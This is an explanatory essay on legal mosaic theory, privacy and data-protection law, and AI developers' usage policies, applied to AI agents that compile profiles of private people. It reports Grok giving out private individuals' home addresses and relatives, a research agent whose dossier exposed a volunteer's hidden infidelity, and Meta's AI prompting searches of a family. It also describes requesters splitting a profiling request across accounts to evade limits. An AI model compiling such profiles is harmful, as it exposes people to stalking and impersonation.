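Mosaic theory began as a government argument for keeping information from the public. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a former CIA officer to submit his writing to the agency before publication. The court reasoned that an item that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who knows the rest, so judges should be slow to overrule the agency. Six years later, in *Halkin v. Helms*, another appeals court compared intelligence work to assembling a mosaic and let the National Security Agency refuse to say whether it had intercepted the messages of opponents of the Vietnam War.

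The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about the agency's experiments on controlling human behaviour. The CIA could withhold the researchers' names, and also the names of their universities because a knowledgeable observer could often identify a researcher from the university. An AI agent makes the same kind of inference when it identifies the author of a pseudonymous post.

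The legal scholar David Pozen examined these cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that individually harmless items can be harmful together, but objected that the argument has no natural limit. An agency can claim that any document might complete some mosaic, and if it need not describe the mosaic, no one can prove it wrong. He wanted judges to keep the theory but demand more specific explanations from agencies.

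Courts split over the same objection in 2002, when the government wanted to close certain deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks. One appeals court accepted that terrorists might combine details from open hearings. Another said the argument would justify closing any hearing.

A rule requiring AI agents to withhold anything that could contribute to an impersonation kit would have the same weakness, because almost any page that mentions Maya Lind, including her race results, could contribute to one.

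### Criminal records and practical obscurity

*Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) applied the idea to an individual's privacy. A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for Charles Medico's rap sheet, its summary of his arrests and convictions. His family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people.

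The Supreme Court rejected the journalists' argument that a rap sheet could hardly be private when most of its entries were already public, usually in a courthouse or police station. It saw a vast difference between records that someone might find after a diligent search across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. The difficulty of that search gave people practical obscurity, which releasing the summary would have removed.

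The Court held that releasing a private citizen's rap sheet to a third party is an unwarranted invasion of privacy when the request seeks no information about the government's own conduct. It didn't have to decide how many entries make a mosaic, because the FBI had already compiled them in one document. It ruled on the whole category because it couldn't consider why the journalists wanted the record, since the Freedom of Information Act generally treats all requesters alike. AI developers are in a similar position because they can rarely verify a requester's purpose.

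The decision restrained only the FBI, so the journalists could still visit every courthouse themselves. In 1989 this would have taken too long to be of much use. An agent can now do the equivalent work for a few dollars wherever the records are online, which weakens the decision's protection even if no one releases a summary.

### Four weeks of driving

The best-known version of mosaic theory concerns the US Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable government searches and seizures. Police generally need a warrant for a "search", which in law covers intrusions on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If what they do isn't a search, the amendment doesn't restrict it.

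Courts traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2012) calls this the sequential approach. For example, if an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court asks whether either act is a search. If neither is, the two together aren't a search either. Under this approach, police could follow a car for as long as they liked, since anyone can see a car on a public road.

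In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., broke with this approach. Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that a stranger might see any one of the suspect's trips, but nobody would see all of them. The full record could also reveal things that no single trip did. In the court's example, a visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman on its own, but more when she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. The court cited the secrecy cases for this idea, which the government had developed to protect its own information, and applied it to protect a suspect from the government.

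The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed on the car by attaching the device. Five justices went further in two opinions. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, concluded that long-term GPS monitoring is a search but short-term monitoring isn't. He did not say how long monitoring must last to become a search, only that four weeks was long enough. His reasoning resembles practical obscurity. Following someone for a long time had always been so difficult and expensive that people could expect the police not to do it.

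Sonia Sotomayor, the fifth justice, asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements. She also pointed out that even brief monitoring can reveal something private, such as a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer.

### From seven days to two hours

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records of the phone masts that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The records gave his location about 101 times a day, but only to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Supreme Court held that the police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of these records, and it left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

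The figure of seven days came from the facts of the case. The police had ordered one of two phone companies to hand over seven days of records, and the Court ruled that this was enough. It had no evidence that seven days of records reveal more than six.

*Carpenter* also limited the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The Court reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone and don't really choose to share a record of everywhere they go.

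The Supreme Court considered the shorter period eight years later in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 while apparently talking on a phone. Police got a warrant that required Google to search its Location History, a service that records the location of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within around twenty metres.

Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 people who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each person's movements, including movements beyond the 150-metre radius. The police then narrowed the list to three people, including Okello Chatrie, and got their names.

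The Court ruled six to three that obtaining his data was a search. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

| Case | Data the police obtained | Period | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maynard* (2010) | GPS record of a car | 28 days | Yes, because of the whole record |
| *Jones* (2012), same facts | GPS record of a car | 28 days | Yes, because of the trespass; five justices would also count long tracking |
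| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone mast records | 7 days | Yes; shorter periods left open |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | 2 hours | Yes, whatever the period |

### Does *Chatrie* extend the mosaic idea or replace it?

Elena Kagan's opinion for the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. A mosaic theorist would have to take that argument seriously, because under mosaic theory a small amount of data may not reveal enough to be a search. Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search, and so have police who tap a phone for a few minutes.

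Two of her other arguments don't depend on aggregation either. One is that a single visit to a clinic or a political rally can be private in itself. The other is that Location History belongs to the user in a way that phone mast records don't, because people consult and edit it like a diary. Both arguments support protecting a type of data.

Her explanation of why this type is dangerous still relies on the mosaic idea. Google's database covered all of a user's movements, and the police could choose afterwards which two hours to look at, so taking only a small extract did little to limit their power. The mosaic in *Chatrie* is what the police could have collected from the database, whereas in *Maynard* it was what they had collected.

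For phone location data, *Chatrie* replaces the mosaic test with protection based on the type of data, although aggregation is still a large part of the reason for protecting that type. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may end mosaic theory in practice, since two hours is such a low threshold. That is plausible for phone data, but less so for data from other sources.

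Cameras that read number plates are the obvious test of mosaic theory. Each photograph shows a car on a public road, but a large network of cameras can show where its driver goes. A district court held that police use of cameras from the company Flock is not a search, according to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). The next month, a federal judge in Oklahoma became the first in the country to rule that a Flock search had violated someone's Fourth Amendment rights, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) sees recent federal and state decisions as moving against the cameras. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

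### The dissent

Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had helped to establish the mosaic idea, dissented. *Carpenter* had protected location data because it revealed the whole of someone's movements, and he argued that two hours is surely too short to do that. Chatrie had also turned Location History on, as only about a third of Google's account holders had, and the search area centred on a public place. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn the service on without explaining how much it records, and that the second batch of data showed people going to homes, a school and a hospital.

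His better argument is about the new boundary. Bank records can show which clinics someone has visited and which churches or parties they support, yet the Fourth Amendment still doesn't protect them. He asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. If protection depends on how much data reveals, it is hard to explain why location qualifies and these records don't. The majority avoided having to set a threshold for the amount of data, but it now has to specify which kinds are protected.

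The justices on each side of the six-to-three vote also disagreed among themselves. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not with Kagan's reasoning, because he considers Location History to be Chatrie's property. Among the dissenters, Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito's argument about *Carpenter* but not his criticism of the new boundary. Clarence Thomas joined only the argument that the Court shouldn't have decided the question.

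### Kerr's four problems

Kerr named the theory in a blog post on the day of the *Maynard* decision, and he has been its most thorough critic. He agrees that courts need to respond when technology makes surveillance easier, but he objects that judging a whole sequence of acts, instead of each act separately, raises four problems that courts would need to solve together.

Courts would first have to choose a standard. *Maynard* asked what a stranger might observe, Alito asked what people expect the police to do, and Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to combine what it records. These tests can give different answers. If the police openly tracked everyone for a month, people would come to expect it, and Alito's test might then protect them less. Courts would also have to decide at which stage the mosaic forms. Storing a month of recordings without ever looking at them would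 be a search under a test based on collection, but not under one based on analysis.

The second problem is grouping. Courts must decide how long and how extensive surveillance has to be to count as a search, which methods count towards the total, and whether to add together the work of different officers and investigations. Suppose police track a suspect by GPS for ten days, by roadside camera for another ten and by phone records for ten more. A court could treat this as one thirty-day search or as three short periods that don't count. If two agencies each follow the same person for two weeks without knowing about each other, a court would have to decide whether to treat their data as four weeks of surveillance.

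The third problem is deciding when a mosaic search is reasonable. Courts could demand a warrant, or accept a weaker justification because no single step would require a warrant. A warrant must describe in detail what the police will search, which is difficult when the search is a pattern that emerges over weeks from several sources. Timing is also a problem, since police might not need a warrant on the first day but find on the twentieth that they should have had one.

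The last problem is choosing a remedy. When police search illegally, courts can exclude the evidence from a trial. With a mosaic, they would have to decide whether to exclude everything or only what the police gathered after crossing the threshold. They would also have to decide who can challenge the search. For example, someone who borrowed the suspect's car for an afternoon appears in only a small part of the record. Courts would also need to decide how to treat evidence that the police found by following up the record, or would have found anyway.

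In a footnote to its *Chatrie* opinion, the Supreme Court treated the second problem as a reason not to have a threshold. It asked whether an officer under a six-hour limit could get six hours of data, skip half an hour and then get six more. It also asked whether simultaneous federal and state investigations would double the allowance.

That is close to what Kerr recommended in 2012, when he argued that if courts must expand protection, they should rule that certain steps are always searches. He was still on the losing side in *Chatrie*. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026), he agreed that the short period should not decide the case, but argued that there was no search because Chatrie had opted in to the service. Afterwards, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the decision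 surprising and suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

Kerr also predicted that courts would take so long to answer his questions that the technology would be obsolete by then. *Chatrie* partly supports his prediction. The robbery was in 2019, and by the time of the decision Google had changed Location History so that police could no longer use it in this way. But the ruling still matters because it covers phone location data more generally.

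### Could a machine find the threshold?

One reply to Kerr is that courts can decide clear cases without an exact line. Alito did this in *Jones* when he concluded that four weeks was too long, and the Court did it again in *Carpenter*. This works for a judge reviewing a finished investigation, but it is much less help to a police officer or an AI developer, who has to know in advance when to stop.

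*When Enough Is Enough* (Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, 2014) proposed that a mosaic exists once a set of data lets a machine-learning program make predictions above a chosen level of accuracy. Under this proposal, if police collect more data than that without a warrant, the search should generally count as unreasonable.

In one study of phone data, programs got no better at inferring people's ethnicity during the first five weeks, then improved sharply, and did so again after 28 weeks. They suddenly got better at identifying a person's partner after five days. Such jumps would give courts a reason to treat four weeks of data differently from four hours.

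The examples also show why the line is hard to draw. A line based on partners falls at five days, while one based on ethnicity falls at five weeks or 28 weeks, and a court can't determine from the data which inference matters. Bellovin and colleagues acknowledge that the data also can't settle how accurate is too accurate. They also want the rule to allow for foreseeable improvements in the programs. That is sensible, because police can run new software on old data, but the threshold would keep falling. If it fell far enough, the rule would protect almost any amount of data, a result *Chatrie* reached by different reasoning.

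Kerr responded on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy that machine learning doesn't resolve how mosaic theory applies. The proposal leaves parts of his four problems unresolved. It measures what data can reveal, but Alito's test concerns what people expect the police to do, and a program can't choose between the two. It addresses how much data makes a mosaic, but not whether two agencies that each hold half the necessary data have conducted a search, or what the remedy should be.

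The method is useful once somebody has made those choices. For example, if a legislature decided that police may not infer a person's religion without a warrant, experiments could estimate how much data that inference takes.

### What carries over to AI agents

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private person who asks an agent for a profile of Maya, or the company that runs the agent. Any restriction on them would have to come from other laws. The amendment can apply when the government enlists a private company to search on its behalf, as Gorsuch pointed out in *Chatrie*. It is unsettled whether the government can still buy personal data from commercial brokers, and in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) answers only "maybe".

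The remedy doesn't transfer to impersonation either, because keeping evidence from a jury wouldn't stop an impostor who has Maya's profile from using it.

The harm in the tracking cases also comes from what a collection reveals about someone, whereas an impersonation kit may reveal nothing new. Maya's podcast clip and her sister's name are both public, and combining them exposes no secret, but it makes an impersonator's call to her sister more likely to work. A threshold based on the number of inferences, like the one Bellovin and colleagues propose, could miss such a kit completely. A threshold for impersonation would have to measure what someone can do with the collection, which also depends on the recipient and the channel.

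The reasoning about effort applies much better to AI agents. In *Reporters Committee* and in Alito's opinion in *Jones*, people had been protected by the effort it took to collect information about them, and technology had removed that effort. Agents have likewise removed the effort of researching a private citizen. The argument is about what people could reasonably expect, so it doesn't depend on whether the collector is a police officer or a stranger.

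*Chatrie*'s solution is harder to apply to agents. The Court could protect a type of data because the police had sought one kind of record from one company. A developer could similarly restrict home addresses, which are sensitive and which agents find accurately. But an agent compiling material to impersonate Maya would draw on a staff page, a wedding post, race results and a podcast, and restricting all of these types of data would make it useless for ordinary research.

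The same case contains a more useful precedent, because a private company, Google, could see the whole request and limited it before anyone had decided whether it was legal. Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate Supreme Court opinion that the police had first asked for further data and account details on all 19 people. Nothing in the warrant stopped them, and they reduced the list only because Google insisted.

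An agent's developer can do that only if it knows which questions belong to the request, which is Kerr's grouping problem again. A requester might ask about Maya's job on Monday and her family on Thursday, use a second account to ask for her photographs, and get the podcast clip through another company's agent. Each developer would see only a few harmless questions. Any rule about collections has to specify which of those questions to count together, and the first developer may have no way of learning about the podcast request.

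## What do the law and AI developers' rules already say about compiling public data?

European data protection law often applies to private parties who compile public data, because it regulates the compiling itself. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to them, and other American law mostly doesn't restrict compiling until someone uses the profile for a regulated purpose or to do harm. AI developers' own rules apply in both Europe and the United States, but they address private information and impersonation more clearly than collections of public facts.

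### Public facts under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is public. Maya's race results and staff photograph are therefore personal data, and anyone subject to the law who compiles them needs a legal basis for using them.

Two European cases come close to the American idea of practical obscurity. In Finland, anyone could ask a tax office about a named person's taxable income. Two companies collected the figures for about 1.2 million people, printed them in a newspaper and offered them by text message. The Finnish authorities banned publication on that scale, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban, even though every figure was already public.

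The other case concerned a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González. A Google search for his name brought up a 1998 newspaper notice about an auction of his property to recover debts. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google could be required to remove such a notice from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep it online. The court reasoned that a search by name produces a structured overview of someone's life from facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect.

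That reasoning applies better to an agent than to a page of links. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, cite the ruling and report that their agent answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read the agent's dossiers on themselves gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to do the same work.

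People who compile data about someone without that person's consent usually rely on "legitimate interests". They must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the subject's interests don't outweigh it. The last requirement depends heavily on what the subject could reasonably expect.

In 2024, the Court of Justice applied the test to the Dutch tennis association, which had sold its members' details to sponsors. The Court accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. It left the final decision to a Dutch court.

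A supplier who wants to confirm that Maya is the club's treasurer would probably pass the test, as long as the agent collected only her role and work contact details and not something the supplier doesn't need, such as her sister's name. An impostor fails the first step of the test because fraud isn't a lawful interest.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sex life, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that they also cover facts someone could infer. In one dossier, Paleka and colleagues' agent put a volunteer's relationships on a timeline, and two overlapped. The volunteer confirmed that this revealed an infidelity he had thought was well hidden. Under the 2022 ruling, a conclusion like that is probably sensitive data even if none of the sources is. The law makes an exception for sensitive facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but he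 had not published this one.

Data about criminal convictions also has special protection, and a private body can generally process it only where EU or national law authorises it. A club member who wants to check whether the new treasurer has a fraud conviction may therefore face a stricter rule than someone who wants to know where she trains.

### Who is responsible when an agent acts for a user?

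The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who looks up a first date is probably exempt, but a swimming club isn't, because it is an organisation. People lose the exemption if they publish what they find. In 2003, the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her fellow volunteers on a web page, including that one had injured her foot.

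The exemption covers only the individual. According to the regulation's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for processing personal data, so a developer isn't exempt just because the person making the request is.

The developer's duties depend on whether it is a "controller", which decides why and how to process data, or a "processor", which follows a controller's instructions. The requester chooses Maya and has a reason for doing so, but the agent, which the developer designed, chooses which pages to open and which facts to keep.

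In the Costeja González case, Google was a controller because it decided how its search engine worked, even though users typed the names. A developer that offers an agent to consumers is in a similar position. A developer that rents a model to another business has a better case for being only a processor, since the other business builds the product.

Two parties can also be joint controllers. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that each is responsible only for the stages of data processing it helps to determine. On that reasoning, a developer might be responsible for compiling Maya's profile but not for a call the requester later makes to her bookkeeper. Courts have not yet settled how to divide responsibility for agents.

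A controller that gets personal data from a source other than the subject must normally tell the subject within a month, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Applied literally, this rule would require a company to notify Maya whenever its agent profiled her. She could also object to the processing or ask the company to erase her data. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* argues that AI companies struggle to honour such rights because of how the models work. Agents make part of the problem easier, since they read pages anew each time and can't open one that the publisher has deleted. But deleting the page won't remove what a model learned from it in training, or a profile that a requester has already saved.

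The law is also hard to enforce against companies based abroad. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database from photographs on the web. Clearview replied that it did no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

### American law depends on what the profile is for

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. In a 2022 decision involving LinkedIn, an appeals court said that scraping a public page is not usually computer hacking under federal law. Scraping can still break a contract with the website.

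The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the oldest federal limit on compiling data about people. It covers companies that regularly assemble information about people so that others can decide whether to give them credit, insurance, a job or a tenancy. The Act applies even if all the information is public. A company that sells such reports must follow reasonable procedures to make them accurate, check that the buyer has a permitted purpose and let subjects dispute mistakes.

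The same ten facts about Maya can therefore be a regulated report when a screening company sends them to her prospective employer, but not when a curious neighbour reads them. People-search websites usually tell customers not to use their profiles for hiring or renting. This disclaimer doesn't protect a company that markets its profiles for those purposes. In 2012, the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle a federal complaint that it had marketed profiles to recruiters. A general-purpose agent probably falls outside the Act unless its developer markets it for decisions such as hiring or renting, though this is unsettled.

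More recently, Spokeo agreed to a preliminary $10 million settlement with people from nine states, according to Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row*. The plaintiffs objected to teaser profiles that used their information to sell subscriptions. Their claim concerned this advertising rather than the compiling of their data, because it rested on the right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their identity.

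California goes further with data brokers, businesses that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, its Delete Act has let residents send a single deletion request to every registered broker. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and act on them. A broker that ignores a request can owe $200 a day.

This would remove some of the ready-made profiles an agent might find, but most of Maya's public information would stay online. The system doesn't cover her club's website or her relative's wedding post, because neither belongs to a broker. California's privacy law also excludes much "publicly available" information, including government records and facts people have made public themselves.

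Anti-doxxing laws apply even later, once someone discloses the information. *Doxxing Safety Pt I* (Barnett, 2026) defines doxxing as deliberately disclosing personal information to bully, harass or intimidate someone, and notes that doxxers can often use legal means. Illinois lets victims sue someone who publishes their details intending others to use them for harm or harassment. A stalker who reads Maya's address and tells nobody hasn't published it, although he may break stalking laws when he acts on it.

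A few laws protect home addresses before anyone misuses them, but only for people in certain jobs. In 2020, a gunman who had compiled a dossier on Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her home and killed her son Daniel. The state passed Daniel's Law that year, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that businesses stop disclosing their home addresses.

### The free-speech limit

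American legislators also have less room than European ones to restrict compiling data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that required a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell records of what the doctor prescribed, or drug companies could use those records in marketing. Researchers and others could still get the same records. The Court ruled six to three that the law restricted speech based on its content and speaker. It treated creating and sharing information as speech, so a state can't defend every limit on data as ordinary business regulation.

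The decision left some room for privacy law. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had protected the records more consistently, with only a few narrow exceptions. The dissenters considered Vermont's law a routine commercial regulation that deserved much less scrutiny.

A later case involved the kind of compiling that agents now do. In 2016, a California blogger who wrote as Publius collected the home addresses and phone numbers of 40 state legislators who had voted for gun-control laws, and published them in protest. State officials used a California statute to demand the list's removal. A federal judge blocked them from enforcing the statute against him, partly because he had found the information in public sources and used it to comment on a political issue.

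A statute that banned agents from combining public facts would probably face the same objection, especially if it exempted journalists but not bloggers, or research but not marketing. Courts have not settled whether an agent's output counts as its user's speech, its developer's or nobody's. The First Amendment restricts governments, however, so a developer can adopt limits that a legislature could not impose.

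### When does impersonation become illegal?

An impostor who takes money by posing as Maya commits fraud, with or without AI. Even before he contacts anyone, he may also be breaking a US federal identity-fraud statute, which makes it a crime to possess another person's "means of identification" with the intent to commit certain crimes. The term covers names, birth dates and voice prints, as well as information that identifies someone only when combined with other facts. Possessing an impersonation kit can therefore be a crime, but only if prosecutors can prove what its owner meant to do with it, and an AI developer who sees the same facts lacks that proof.

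Other federal rules cover specific targets and methods. A 1999 law makes it illegal to trick a bank into revealing a customer's details, even if the impostor never uses the account. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that cloned voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies.

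The FTC also proposed extending its rule to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would cover companies that supply goods or services when they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use them for impersonation. The FTC had not finalised it by the end of 2025. The provision on suppliers would matter most to agent developers, because a court would have to decide which requests give them reason to know that a customer will impersonate someone.

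State laws on online impersonation vary. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The impersonation must be credible, meaning that another person would reasonably believe it or did believe it. An email that persuaded Maya's bookkeeper could meet this test even if her sister would not have believed it.

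Likeness laws protect a person's identity even when there is no fraud. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's protection for names and images to voices. It also allows lawsuits against people who distribute tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of someone's voice or likeness, which would not include a general research agent. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and appearance. Denmark's government proposed a similar right the same year. These laws and proposals all concern the finished imitation, and none would stop anyone from collecting the facts it uses.

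Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as convincing fake images, audio or video. It has also required companies that make generators to mark their synthetic output so that software can detect it, though an amendment gave generators already on the market a few extra months.

Neither duty offers Maya much protection. An impostor won't label his fake, and the disclosure duty for text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, so it doesn't cover a private email to a bookkeeper. The machine-readable marks may help a platform that checks for them, but a person answering the phone can't hear them.

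The Act bans one kind of compiling outright, the indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. It has no similar ban on written profiles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which examines the Act, warns that agents may violate contextual integrity, but its example is an assistant with broad access to its own user's data. Maya has never used the agent that profiles her.

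The table shows how the law changes as a stranger moves from compiling to deception.

| What happens | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| A person privately asks an agent for a profile of Maya | The requester may be exempt; the developer isn't exempt for that reason | Usually lawful |
| A screening company sends an employer a report on her | The company needs a legal basis | The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies |
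| Someone posts her home address so that others will harass her | The household exemption is lost; national criminal law may also apply | Illegal in some states |
| An impostor keeps a kit, intending fraud | No legitimate interest | Can be a federal crime |
| He phones the bookkeeper in Maya's voice and asks for money | Fraud | Fraud, and in some states criminal impersonation |

### What developers prohibit

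OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". By including "aggregate", the rule comes closer than most laws to addressing aggregation harm. But it applies to private or sensitive information, so each item in Maya's profile could be allowed, and it is unclear whether a collection of public facts can become private.

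Another clause bans evaluating or classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits, and gives "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. This one isn't limited to private sources, so it could cover an agent that worked out someone's religion from public photographs. Read literally, it would also cover much ordinary research on job applicants, so it is hard to predict how OpenAI would enforce it. The policy is much clearer about what people do with the data afterwards. It prohibits impersonation and using people's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

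While usage policies tell customers what they may do, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described how the model should behave, including when a customer breaks the rules. It committed the company to protecting privacy and ruled out mass surveillance. Its privacy section told models with web tools not to compile extensive profiles of people without a clear, legitimate purpose. This is the most direct rule on compiling in any of these documents, though it left "extensive" and "legitimate" undefined.

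OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The requester's intent is the foundation, and the person being profiled has to rely mainly on harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

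Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the rule on profiles has probably survived in some form. He notes that the Spec now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules. A new note bars the model from getting round restrictions by delegating work or acting indirectly, which should matter when one agent splits the work of compiling a profile among several others. A request for a private person's profile with no reason given is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

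The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibits collecting private information, such as non-public contact details and health data, without permission. It also bans impersonation and tracking people's location or communications without consent. The policy protects a phone number that Maya has kept private, but barely addresses one published on her club's website.

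Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values to weigh. It also treats free availability as a reason to worry less about providing information, which favours compiling, since every fact in a public profile is available somewhere. But it recommends that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might send the same message, which can weigh against compiling because it helps when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

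The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI bans using personal data without legally required consent, tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and impersonating someone to deceive others without disclosing the impersonation. The first ban depends on local law, so the same profile could break it in one country and not in another. Google also allows exceptions, such as for education or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

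| Document | Closest rule on compiling | Covers combining public facts? | Number or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies, November 2026 | No aggregating or profiling of private or sensitive information | Unclear; inferring sensitive attributes is banned | None |
| OpenAI Model Spec, 2025 version | No extensive profiles without a legitimate purpose | Yes, in general terms | None |
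| Anthropic usage policy, September 2025 | No unauthorised collection of private information | Not expressly | None |
| Anthropic constitution, January 2026 | Weigh privacy against other values | Only through its advice on split tasks | None |
| Google prohibited-use policy, December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring without consent | Not expressly | None |

No document sets a maximum number of facts, so a requester can't tell whether ten facts about Maya are acceptable but eleven aren't. The developers may have more precise internal instructions. Keeping these private could be useful, because an impostor could stay just under a published limit, but it also means outsiders can't check whether a developer follows its own rule.

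### EPIC's complaint about home addresses

In *Dear Chatbots*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, urges AI companies not to "fuel data broker-driven doxxing" (Sherman, 2026). Sherman starts from a test by the technology site Futurism, which gave the names of 33 people who weren't public figures to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok returned correct current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four more. Some of the home addresses clearly came from a data broker.

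Sherman then asked four other chatbots for "someone's home address", and all of them declined. His question named nobody, so the replies show what the companies want their chatbots to say about addresses, but not what the chatbots would do if given Maya's name and town. Chen and colleagues found that models often stop refusing once they can search.

When he asked where else he could look, Google's Gemini immediately named several people-search sites. OpenAI's ChatGPT at first described such services only in general terms, then named ten when he asked. He considers ChatGPT's answer slightly better because he had to make a second request to get the names, but he accepts that an ordinary search engine would lead a violent person to the same sites.

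He wants developers to stop their chatbots from giving out home addresses or explaining how to find them elsewhere. He also wants AI companies to stop lobbying to keep the scraping and digitising of public records legal, though he doesn't expect them to agree, because they depend on scraping for training data. A ban on giving out addresses would be the easiest of these demands to turn into a rule, since it concerns one type of fact and doesn't require anyone to count. A ban on explaining how to find them is harder, because a process server or a tenant with a legal claim may need the same directions as a stalker.

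No developer appears to have answered Sherman publicly. In an earlier overview of its privacy practices, OpenAI said it excludes known personal-data aggregators from its training data. That makes a model less likely to have memorised Maya's address, but an agent that searches the web can still read it on a broker's page.

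## Should AI agents refuse to compile profiles of people?

Developers already handle requests for profiles differently. When Chen and colleagues asked for profiles of 30 researchers, Google's research product refused every time and its competitors never did. A developer has roughly three options: refuse to profile private individuals, limit what a profile contains, or provide one only when the requester meets a condition, such as having the subject's consent.

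### What refusing would protect

Public records used to be hard to collect, and that difficulty protected people. Sherman writes that to get a paper record, a stalker had to know roughly where the person lived, visit a government office, complete the necessary steps and perhaps wait. Data brokers reduced this to typing a name, often with an approximate age to distinguish people with the same name.

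Harrison Dupré writes in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that data brokers' sites are crowded and difficult to parse, but that Grok is remarkably efficient at checking them against social media, workplace and school pages. The reporters asked only for addresses, but Grok often added current phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses.

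The subjects of these profiles also never agreed to them, and children have even less say than adults. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that after a mother shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, Meta's AI prompted her to look up information about her family. A rule about which requests to refuse wouldn't have helped, because the product itself suggested the search.

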